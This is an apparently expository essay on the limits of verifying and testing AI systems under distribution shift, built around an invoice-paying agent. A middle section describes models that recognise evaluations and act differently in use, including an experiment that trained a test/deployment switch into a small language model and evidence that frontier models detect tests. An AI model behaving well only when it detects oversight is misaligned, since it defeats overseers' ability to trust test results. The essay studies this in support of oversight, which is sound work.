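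A proof like this covers every input in the region it describes, however rare, so it still holds if some of those inputs become more common. No sample of past cases can give the same protection against this kind of covariate shift. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to the convolutional networks common in image recognition. But a network of 300 units is tiny compared with a large language model, and "close and on a collision course" is much easier to express in numbers than "this payment was justified".

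### The "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws the much stronger conclusion from results of this kind that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules for a task, but that safe training needs comprehensive examples, which nobody can produce without knowing all the rules. The auditor is a counterexample to the last step, because she can judge invoices one at a time without a complete rulebook. An agent may or may not generalise correctly from her judgements to a new kind of invoice, but Yao assumes that it will fail.

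Yao supports the argument with five mathematical "pillars". The geometric one is that safe networks have zero volume in the space of all possible parameter settings, so a random choice would never find one. The proof uses a safety margin that varies continuously with the parameters. But because the margin is continuous, if a network exceeds the required margin, all networks with sufficiently similar parameters do too, and together they fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold. A related theorem concludes that training will almost never reach the safe set, but it assumes as an axiom that the set is too thin for a typical path to hit.

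The computational argument is stronger. Yao takes a logical formula with $m$ yes-or-no variables and builds a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input, and checking this is as hard as the hardest problems in coNP, the counterpart of NP for claims that no counterexample exists. A formula that isn't always true may be false for just one of its $2^m$ inputs, so the proof applies only if the overseer wants to detect error rates as low as $2^{-m}$.

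Once a system has 30 variables, $2^{-m}$ is below $10^{-9}$, and it shrinks further as the system grows. The proof therefore doesn't cover a required error rate of $10^{-9}$ for complex systems, although Yao says that practical requirements such as this one fall within its range. A tester who tried about three billion random inputs and saw no failures could be 95% confident that the error rate was below $10^{-9}$. This would take substantial resources, and the result would hold only while inputs in use came from the same distribution as the test inputs, but it wouldn't require the exponential search in Yao's theorem.

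Another theorem is meant to extend impossibility results from perfect safety to every looser standard. Its proof treats the systems that meet a looser standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, but the reverse is true, because allowing more errors can only add acceptable systems.

Yao's best defence of worst-case reasoning is that a capable system with bad objectives will look for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. That justifies wanting a guarantee over all inputs, but the hardness result is about the worst case over all systems, and developers can choose to build one that is easier to check. They have less choice if training might produce a system that hides its own flaws, but showing that training would do this takes more than a theorem about logical formulas. The hardness result itself is close to what Katz and colleagues had already proved, and it doesn't show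 that safety is impossible.

### Building systems that people can check

Programmers have dealt with undecidability for decades by using tools that sometimes return no answer. A termination prover, for example, tries to prove that a program will finish by finding a quantity that falls with every step and can't fall forever, such as the number of unpaid invoices in a queue. If it can't find one, it returns "unknown", even though the program may be fine. Many static analysers, which examine code without running it, also warn about some harmless programs to avoid missing harmful ones. Such a tool can be sound, meaning that it never approves a bad program, and Rice's theorem only guarantees that it will fail to approve some good ones. The programmer can then rewrite those programs in a form that the tool can handle.

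Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend designing AI systems to have the desired property from the start. Developers would begin with a few components proved to have the property and combine them only by operations that preserve it, so every resulting system would have it too. For example, a layer of a neural network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. An agent runs a model in a loop that might never end, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

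They also propose a filter, in which a "judge" function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a default that it accepts. For the invoice agent, the default could be to hold the invoice for a person to review. Every output of the combined system then passes the judge, without anyone having to verify the model inside it.

The paper's title overstates its result, since a program that always halts can still have undecidable behaviour. For example, a program could take a number $n$, run another program $T$ for $n$ steps, and make a fraudulent payment if $T$ has finished by then. It halts for every $n$, but it commits fraud for some $n$ if and only if $T$ ever halts. To make safety decidable, developers have to limit the size of the inputs as well as guarantee halting. Melo and colleagues do this in their main example, a network with inputs of $L$ bits, and they acknowledge that checking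 all $2^L$ of them is intractable. They also say that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned.

The filter avoids the search but needs a correct judge, and they set aside the problem of writing one. A judge that approves any payment matching the attached document will approve the computing firm's inflated bills, because the firm writes its own usage reports.

### Guarantees that depend on a world model

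A judge that looks only at the agent's output can't tell whether the company got anything for its money. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) addresses this with three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. A world model predicts the effects of the AI system's outputs. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The system can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

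The world model could be anything from a trained simulator that nobody understands to a description that researchers have proved to follow from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues want people to be able to inspect it where possible, because models that learn from data are often confidently wrong in new situations. They doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and accurate. Instead, the model could allow for a set of actions a person might take, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe whichever one they take. This makes the guarantee more robust, but if the set is too wide, the verifier may not be able to approve anything useful.

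The obvious objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and the world may be too complicated to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system is safe for $n$ steps according to the model, the system will be safe in reality with probability at least

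$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, but only 37% if it is one in a thousand.

They also argue that an AI system which could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the system might have such a model in a form that its overseers couldn't read or check. Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

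A stated assumption can still become false under distribution shift, though. Developers have to estimate $\varepsilon$ from past experience, and the formula gives no protection if the error rate rises when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues expect conditions to change, partly because powerful AI systems will themselves create unprecedented situations. Suppose the invoice agent's world model assumes that an attached document shows what the company received. That was reasonable when warehouse staff signed every delivery note. Once the computing firm starts attaching its own usage reports, the proof is still valid relative to the model, but the company pays for computing time it never received. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making it possible to monitor the world model's assumptions while the system is in use, which here could be as simple as checking who signed the document.

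## Can tests show how a system will behave in conditions that were not tested?

An auditor has to rely on tests if she has neither a proof about the agent's code nor a world model she trusts. How much she can infer from the results about the agent's behavior next month depends on how next month's invoices differ from the ones she tested it on.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the vendor tests the invoice agent on 10,000 invoices, drawn independently from the company's ordinary business, and the agent handles every one correctly. If it failed on a fraction $p$ of such invoices, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.03%. So the vendor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, as long as conditions stay the same. Ten thousand small variations on the same 50 invoices would be much weaker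 evidence, because the tests would not be independent.

Now suppose the mix of invoices changes, but no invoice becomes more than 100 times as common as before, and the right treatment of each one stays the same. The weight $\beta(x)$, which compares an input's new probability with its old one, is then at most 100. The new failure rate is

$$\sum_{x \text{ fails}} p_{\text{new}}(x) = \sum_{x \text{ fails}} \beta(x)\,p_{\text{old}}(x) \le 100 \times 0.03\% = 3\%.$$

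The rate would get that high only if all the invoices the agent mishandles became 100 times as common, so the true rate may be much lower. But to guarantee a rate of at most 0.03% after a shift of this size, the vendor would need about a million tests without an error.

Tests cannot bound the failure rate on invoices that could not have occurred in testing, since the agent might fail on every one. If 5% of next month's invoices come from the computing supplier and the rest stay within the factor of 100, the best guarantee is a failure rate of at most 8%. More tests on goods invoices would reduce the 3% from the familiar suppliers but not the other 5%.

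### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that gaps like this make it impossible to certify AI systems over open-ended inputs. The main example is a family of simple systems that each take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if the number is above a threshold $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so $\theta$ must be at most 0.05. A system with threshold 0.04 is aligned and one with threshold 0.06 is not, but they give the same output everywhere except between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that never tries a number in that interval must give them the same verdict.

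More generally, $n$ queries divide the range into $n+1$ gaps, and at least one gap must be $1/(n+1)$ wide or wider. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems falls in the middle of that gap. The verifier can't tell thresholds just below the boundary from thresholds just above it, so to stay sound it must reject them all. The aligned systems it rejects have thresholds that fill an interval at least

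$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)}$$

wide. With nine queries at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the boundary at 0.05, it would have to reject every aligned system with a threshold above 0.

Agarwal combines this with known results on how hard neural networks are to verify, and concludes that no procedure can be sound, complete and tractable, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. A procedure can have any two of the three properties. Solvers such as Reluplex are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Methods that compute rough bounds on a network's output are fast and sound but sometimes reach no verdict. A procedure that approves everything is fast and complete but not sound. Agarwal puts scores based on human preferences in this last group, because they are quick to apply but measure something other than the intended goal.

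The proof of the theorem about queries relies on the unstated premise that a verifier can only run the system on inputs, although Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself. In the example, the system's only parameter is its threshold, so a verifier could read the parameter and compare it with 0.05. That verifier would be sound, complete and almost instant.

Even a verifier limited to queries can do much better than the formula implies. The verifier is given the requirement, so it can query the system at 0.05. If it approves only systems that output 1 there, it never approves a bad one, and the only good one it rejects has a threshold of exactly 0.05. Agarwal's proof avoids this by setting the boundary only after the verifier has chosen its queries, so the verifier has to choose them without knowing the requirement. The proof also treats the queries as fixed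 in advance. A verifier that chooses each query based on the previous answers can keep halving the interval that contains the threshold, so ten queries would leave a gap of about 1/2,048 instead of 1/22.

Agarwal's own experiment used a method that reads parameters. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs were between 0.5 and 1, then applied interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values each unit can take for a given range of inputs. The method proved that the network met the requirement on up to 49% of the region and was inconclusive on 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma, but the proof covered infinitely many inputs, which a verifier limited to queries could not have achieved. The method may have failed on larger regions only because its bounds were too loose. The network may also have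 broken the requirement somewhere, since it was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points.

The argument is much stronger for an auditor with black-box access to a complicated system. The invoice agent has no single threshold for her to test near, and she doesn't know where it would make mistakes. Agarwal is also right that a safety claim should state which inputs it covers, and that making sure those inputs match the conditions of use can be harder than the verification.

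### When the new inputs are visible but the answers are not

Once the new invoices start to arrive, the auditor can look at them even if nobody has yet worked out how to treat them. Researchers call the problem of using such information domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how badly a rule can do in new conditions. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, it is

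$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $h$ is a rule that sorts inputs into two groups, such as invoices to pay and invoices to hold. Its error rate is $\varepsilon_S(h)$ under the old conditions and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ under the new ones. The other two terms depend on the class of rules that $h$ belongs to. Two rules in the class may disagree more often on new inputs than on old ones, or less often, and $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is the largest such difference for any pair. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single rule in the class achieves. If the old error rate is 1%, half the divergence is 4% and $\lambda$ is 2%, the new error rate is at most 7%.

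The auditor can estimate the divergence without knowing any correct answers, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The more accurate the classifier is, the larger the divergence. The number of examples she needs depends on the VC dimension of the class, a measure of how rich a class of yes-or-no functions is. She can't estimate $\lambda$ this way, because it depends on the correct answers under the new conditions. A richer class is more likely to contain a rule that works in both settings, which lowers $\lambda$, but it also contains more pairs of rules that agree on old inputs and disagree on new ones, which raises the divergence. The class of rules that a large neural network can represent is so rich that the bound may well exceed 100% and be uninformative.

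Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can manage with fewer assumptions in general if it sees correct answers only for the old inputs. Their construction uses closely spaced points on a line. The old inputs are the odd-numbered points, whose correct answer is always 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points. A simple rule, such as one that outputs 1 below some threshold and 0 above it, can hardly separate the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. The shift also counts as a covariate shift, because no point belongs to both sets, so no point's answer has changed.

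The correct answer for the even points could still be 0 throughout or 1 throughout, and the learner would get the same data either way. Whatever rule it learned, its error rates in the two cases would add up to 100%. So for any learner, in at least one of the cases there is at least a 50% chance that it gets half or more of the new inputs wrong. A related construction shows that covariate shift combined with a small $\lambda$ is not enough either. A small divergence combined with a small $\lambda$ is enough, even without the covariate shift assumption.

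Assuming that each input keeps its correct answer helps little, because it gives no information about the answer to an input that has never occurred before. The usual remedy, reweighting the old examples to resemble the new conditions, is also unreliable here. Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and ruins it in the other.

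These theorems are about learning a rule, but they also limit what testing can show. If an auditor could always tell from old answers and new inputs whether a rule still worked, she could also choose correctly between "always 0" and "always 1" for the even points, which the theorems rule out. She can avoid this limit by getting some correct answers under the new conditions. If she works out the right treatment of 300 randomly chosen computing invoices and finds that the agent handled all of them correctly, she can again be 95% confident that its error rate for that supplier is below about 1%.

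However, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. In some settings, most of these examples can be inputs from the new conditions without answers, which are often much cheaper to collect. But none of this helps before the new conditions exist, or where the first mistake would do irreversible harm.

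### Infinitely many rules fit the evidence

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, believes that no amount of testing can show how an AI system will behave in untested conditions. In the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan compares two rules that a language model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All behaviour before that date fits both rules equally well. (The date has passed, but the argument works with any future date.) Since infinitely many such rules fit any finite body of evidence, Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably tell which one a model has learned until it misbehaves. Arvan extends this conclusion to methods that inspect a model's internal computations, because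 they too produce only finite evidence.

The argument is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An object is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, but the two rules make different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

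The main reply is that this is a problem for all learning from experience. A colleague's 20 years of honesty are consistent with the theory that they will start lying next week, and every successful test of a bridge design is consistent with the theory that steel will weaken next year. If the existence of such alternatives made trust unreasonable, it would be unreasonable to trust anyone or anything. The problem also applies to Arvan's own proposal in Scientific American, which is to keep AI systems in line as societies do people, through policing, military power and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. The evidence that deterrence works is also finite, so it is consistent with the theory that deterrence will stop working in 2030.

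Counting the bad rules also doesn't show how likely they are. Infinitely many rules can have a total probability of just 1%, if the first has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, and so on. Their probability depends on which rules training tends to produce, and those clearly aren't a random sample of the rules that fit the data. In the CoinRun experiments, a little variation in the coin's position did much to correct the agent, although infinitely many bizarre rules would also have fitted the varied levels. Without that variation, the agent had learned a rule that was wrong but simple. So the auditor should worry most about simple rules that differ from the intended one, and she can often design tests for those once she has thought of them.

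A preference for simple rules needs its own defence. Someone whose language had "grue" and its reverse, "bleen", as basic words would need a date to define "green", and might think our rule was the complicated one. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, proposes that we have to define the complexity of a model's assumptions together with the idea of a direct measurement. This seems promising, since a detector for green needs only light from the object, while a detector for grue would also need the date when someone first examined it. Scorzato also treats the philosophy of science as a science with the usual limitations, so a solution to the riddle doesn't have to provide a certainty that other sciences lack.

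The auditor therefore has to decide which assumptions about generalisation she has good reason to accept. She can test some of them. Suppose the vendor picks 20 kinds of supplier and, for each kind, trains a version of the agent without its invoices and then tests that version on them. If the agent copes with 19 of the 20 kinds, she has some evidence of how it handles unfamiliar suppliers. She still has to assume that the computing supplier is not much stranger than those 20, but she can use its invoices and contracts to argue for or against that assumption.

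### Systems that can recognise a test

An AI system's behaviour may depend on whether it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what tests can show in that case. Its theorem assumes that the overseer sees a finite set of interactions, that a system's behaviour may depend on signs of testing, and that two possible systems behave identically in every interaction the test can produce but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no analysis of the test results can tell the two systems apart, because both are equally likely to produce any given result.

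The last assumption does most of the work. It is essentially the situation of the auditor with two agents that treat goods invoices alike, so the theorem adds little to that argument. Santos-Grueiro also derives a more useful bound. Let $I$ be the mutual information between what the system observes and whether it is in testing or in use. If the two are equally likely, $I$ is 0 when the observations give no clue and about 0.69 when they always give the answer away. Then

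$$V \le \sqrt{2I},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between testing and use in the probability of any kind of behaviour. If $I$ is 0.005, a kind of fraud that never occurs in testing can occur at most 10% of the time in use. Once $I$ reaches 0.5, the bound is 100% and no longer helps.

So overseers can limit the difference by making tests look like real use. But the system also observes its ordinary inputs. If all the test invoices are for goods and some of the real ones are for computing time, the invoices give the system a clue about whether it is being tested, even if nothing about the tests looks artificial.

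Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid by a bridge without falling into lava. The bridge always has guardrails in testing, but only half the time in use. One version of the agent is always careful to avoid the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, both versions failed about 0.01% of the time. In use, the careful version failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48% of the time. More tests would not have revealed this difference, because every test layout had guardrails.

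Santos-Grueiro also built a switch of this kind into Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight language model, by training it to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The switch was easy to train, and the model gave the correct label on every new prompt. But the switch depended heavily on the exact wording of the announcements. When Santos-Grueiro reworded them, the model usually gave no valid label or the wrong one, and it almost never gave the deployment label.

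Santos-Grueiro argues that a bias towards simple solutions will not reliably prevent such behaviour, because about 1,500 examples were enough to produce it. This is a fair claim about what standard training methods can produce. But the experiment rewarded the switch directly, so it gives little evidence about how often training would produce one unintentionally.

There is better evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model they tried from each of Anthropic, OpenAI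 and Google did better than that company's older ones, so later models may well do better still.

An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cut-off score flags test transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than real ones ($1-\sqrt{2 \times 0.11} \approx 0.53$). A system that misbehaved whenever the score was below that cut-off would misbehave at least 53 points more often in use than in tests. This is a rough guide, since the models judged whole transcripts, while a system in use has to decide before it has seen the rest of the conversation. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may differ from a company's actual traffic.

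A model may have the ability that the benchmark measures without using it. Li and colleagues cite some evidence that models recognise tests unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in its scheming tests. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models may also recognise tests without saying so. Recognising a test could make a model behave better or worse than it would in use. It might behave worse if it treats a simulation as harmless.

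This ability weakens the reply from induction. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce "behave well until 1 January", but training could reward "behave well when someone is checking", because overseers can penalise only the misbehaviour they detect. This second rule is also fairly simple and depends on a cue the system can detect, so a preference for simple rules doesn't exclude it. Tests that the system recognises provide no evidence against it either. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the system behaves well only when it recognises a test, and a 90% chance that it always behaves well, 10,000 clean results on tests it recognised should leave those figures unchanged.

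People also behave better when someone is watching, and we trust them partly because of what they did when they thought nobody was. Overseers can try to collect the same kind of evidence about AI systems, and tests can expose frequent misbehaviour even if the system usually recognises them. Suppose the agent fails to recognise one test in ten, independently each time, and mishandles 1% of invoices when it detects no test. In 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognise about 1,000, and the chance that it handled all of those correctly would be about 0.004%.

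Realistic tests can be hard to make, though. One technique is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that conversations originally written by Claude models still looked more like real use to the judging model than those by GPT or Gemini models, even after the judging model had rewritten the last nine messages. Replayed conversations evidently keep traces of their origin, which a system might learn to use to recognize a test.

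The calculation above also fails if the agent waits for a sign that no test can imitate. Such an agent would miss many opportunities to misbehave, which would limit the damage in a low-stakes setting. But where a single act could do irreversible harm, one opportunity might be enough. Arvan's argument is more persuasive in this case, because testers can simulate control over critical infrastructure but can't safely give a system real control to see what it does.

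## Can an overseer cope with any change if it may decline to judge?

An overseer that can abstain may decline to judge an input and pass it to a person or a safe default. The impossibility theorems about domain adaptation do not cover such an overseer, because they concern learners that must answer every time. But an overseer that always abstained would never make a mistake, so a useful guarantee has to limit abstentions as well as errors.

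### When old cases settle new ones

Suppose the company requires a manager to approve any bill above a certain limit, but the overseer doesn't know the limit and has to learn from past cases whether the agent should pay a bill or hold it. We write each bill as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100,000 dollars. The correct rule is to hold every bill above the limit and pay the rest.

Suppose first that all past bills were between 0.2 and 0.4, and that the right answer was "pay" up to 0.30 and "hold" from 0.31. The threshold must lie between 0.30 and 0.31. A bill of 0.95 is far outside the range of past cases, but every threshold that fits those cases gives "hold", so the overseer can judge it with certainty. It has to abstain only on bills between 0.30 and 0.31.

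Suppose that past bills went up to 0.5 and the right answer was always "pay". The threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 upwards. The agent should hold a bill of 0.7 if the threshold is 0.6, but pay it if the threshold is 0.8. The overseer therefore has to abstain on everything above 0.5. But an input can look very unusual and still have a settled answer, as the 0.95 bill did, and a detector that flagged every unfamiliar input would have sent that bill to a person unnecessarily.

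Abstaining wherever the rules that fit the past cases disagree can lead to abstaining on every input, even when conditions haven't changed, as Kalai and Kanade (2021) warn in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*. Suppose the company should pay every invoice except possibly one fraudulent one, whose number nobody knows. Any new invoice might be the fraudulent one, so an overseer that abstains this way would hold them all, although paying them all would cause at most one mistake. But if someone submitted the same new invoice 500 times, paying it each time could cause 500 mistakes. To tell these situations apart, the overseer has to look at the new invoices as a group before it decides which ones to judge.

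### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, developed a general method of this kind. In what they call PQ learning, $P$ is the distribution of old inputs and $Q$ is the distribution of new ones. The learner receives examples from $P$ with their correct answers and examples from $Q$ without answers. It produces a classifier and a rule for which inputs to reject, meaning that it abstains on them. With high probability, two rates must both be small:

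- the rate at which it accepts an input from $Q$ and gets it wrong
- the rate at which it rejects an input from $P$.

This must hold for every $P$ and $Q$, however different they are. The rejection limit applies under the old conditions, $P$, even though the company cares about the new ones, $Q$, because no method could limit rejections under every possible $Q$. The new inputs might all be ones whose answers the old cases leave open. The limit under $P$ stops the overseer from rejecting everything.

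The guarantee assumes covariate shift, so each input keeps its correct answer. It also assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the rules in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1, because some threshold can give either answer for one bill, but no threshold holds the smaller of two bills and pays the larger. Rules that hold every bill within some range have a VC dimension of 2, because no range can include the smallest and largest of three bills and leave out the middle one. With a higher VC dimension, the learner generally needs more examples to rule out the wrong rules.

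The algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule $h$ from the class that gives the right answer on every old example.
2. Search the class for a rival rule that agrees with $h$ on every old example but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If the rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two disagree and return to step 2.
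4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ on whatever remains.

In the second threshold example, $h$ might be "always pay". The rival that disagrees with it most has a threshold of 0.5. If more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new bills are above 0.5, the overseer declines to judge any of them. Otherwise, it uses $h$ to judge them all and accepts a small risk of error.

This works because the correct rule is one of the possible rivals. It belongs to the class and fits every old example, although the overseer doesn't know which rule it is. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new inputs and the algorithm still accepted them, the correct rule would disagree with $h$ on all of those inputs. The search would then find a rival that disagrees with $h$ on at least as many accepted inputs, and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the new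 inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds. Since every rival agrees with $h$ on the old examples, the algorithm never rejects any of those. A standard statistical argument extends this to most future inputs from the old conditions.

With $n$ old examples, $n$ new ones and VC dimension $d$, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the rejection rate on $P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$, where

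$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

For threshold rules, 10,000 examples of each kind guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error rate of at most 19% and a rejection rate of at most 9%. With a million of each, these bounds fall to about 2% and 1%. They shrink roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, whereas ordinary learning without a shift achieves about $d/n$. For some classes, no PQ learner can do substantially better than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

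### Inputs chosen to fool the overseer

A version of the guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows $h$ chooses the new inputs, because the overseer decides what to reject after it has seen them. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained a classifier, found one image of each letter that it misclassified, and added 3,000 almost identical copies of each to the new inputs. SelectiveNet, an existing neural network that can abstain, misclassified these copies because it decides when to abstain without looking at the new inputs as a group. In a simple version of their approach, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and rejected inputs that looked clearly new. This method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

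This protection could matter if the agent under oversight is looking for bad payments that the overseer will approve. Suppose the overseer's input is an invoice and what the agent did with it. If the agent begins to cheat once testing ends, the overseer sees different combinations of invoices and payments, but the same payment is still right or wrong for the same invoice. So a change in the agent's behaviour can be a covariate shift for the overseer, even if the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. However, the invoice and payment must contain enough information to determine whether the payment was right, and a usage report written by the supplier may not provide it.

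The overseer also needs a batch of new cases before it can decide which to judge. It could hold the day's payments until evening and review them together before the agent sends any money.

### What abstaining costs

PQ learning sets no fixed limit on rejections under the new conditions, but the rejection rate can exceed the rate under the old conditions by at most the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If 5% of new invoices come from the computing supplier and the rest are distributed as before, the distance is 0.05, so the overseer sends at most $\epsilon^*$ plus 5% of the invoices to a person. If all the business moves to the new supplier, the distance is 1 and the overseer may reject everything.

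The overseer doesn't always reject that much. In the first threshold example, it could judge every new bill even if they were all above 0.9 and didn't overlap with the old ones. But if the old cases don't determine the new answers, it should reject nearly everything. The guarantee then holds, but the company gets almost no help from the overseer.

Kalai and Kanade work out the trade-off in terms of cost. They let a mistake cost 1 and an abstention cost a smaller amount $\alpha$, and choose when to abstain so as to minimise the highest possible cost under any rule that fits the old examples. The overseer knows all the quantities in this calculation, so it doesn't need to know $P$, $Q$ or the correct rule. The expected cost per input is at most

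$$\alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n},$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose that a mistaken payment costs 100 dollars and a manual review costs 5, so $\alpha$ is 0.05. With threshold rules, 10,000 examples and a distance of 20%, the expected cost is at most about 1.30 dollars per invoice. With a distance of 100% the bound is 5.30 dollars, which is slightly more than the cost of reviewing everything by hand.

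The calculation assumes that somebody can give the right answer for 5 dollars. If no reviewer can tell whether 80 hours of "architecture optimisation" were worth paying for, referring the invoice to one does not settle the question. The company can leave the invoice unpaid for a while, but a system in the middle of a surgical operation may have no equally safe default. An overseer may also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using PQ learning to classify people's gender from photographs, a task on which commercial systems have been highly inaccurate for darker-skinned faces. They recommend collecting more varied data, or in some cases not using machine learning at all.

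### Finding the rival rule can take too long

Step 2 of Rejectron requires a search through the whole class of rules, which can be very slow even for simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives a method that needs a less demanding kind of search, and proves that PQ learning is exactly as hard as learning from data in which only one of the two answers may be wrong. It also gives evidence that this is difficult, using conjunctions, which are rules such as "pay if the order matches and the delivery note is signed". Ordinary learners handle conjunctions easily, but a fast PQ learner for them would also give a fast way to learn DNFs, which are rules made of several conjunctions joined by "or". Computer scientists have looked for a fast way to learn DNFs for decades without success.

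An overseer might save computation by making a cruder decision. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), the learner either accepts or rejects the whole batch of new inputs. Soundness here means that if the learner accepts, its classifier has a low error rate on the new inputs. Completeness means only that it accepts when the old and new inputs have the same distribution. One of the paper's methods calculates averages over the new inputs, such as the average bill and the average of the bill multiplied by the number of days to payment, and rejects the batch if any average is too far from its old value. Another narrows down the candidates for the correct rule and checks that few new inputs fall where the remaining candidates disagree, as with the bills between 0.30 and 0.31.

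These methods are reasonably fast for some classes if the old inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. One such class is halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features of an input and compare the total with a cutoff. But Klivans and colleagues found other classes for which checking for shift is much slower than ordinary learning. For convex sets, known methods of ordinary learning take time that grows roughly as $2^{\sqrt{d}}$, where $d$ is now the number of features, but any method in their model needs time at least exponential in $d$. With 100 features, ignoring constants, ordinary learning takes about a thousand steps and checking for shift takes about $10^{30}$.

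Their method based on averages could also reject an entire batch because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reduced this problem by removing the groups of new inputs that stood out most from the old ones. For several standard classes and distributions, the learner could then accept batches with a moderate shift. This removal step also gave the first PQ learners for these classes whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

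Two papers from May 2026 clarify how much computation an overseer needs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that rejecting whole batches is no easier than rejecting single inputs when nothing is known about the old distribution. If a learner accepts a batch, its classifier can judge everything in it. If it rejects the batch, it must have detected some difference between old and new inputs, which gives a weak way to guess whether a single input is old or new. Combining many of these guesses divides the inputs into regions where the learner accepts, regions of almost only new inputs, which the overseer rejects, and regions with so few new inputs that errors there hardly matter. A fast learner that rejects whole batches would therefore give a fast PQ learner, so the evidence that PQ learning is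 hard also applies to rejecting whole batches.

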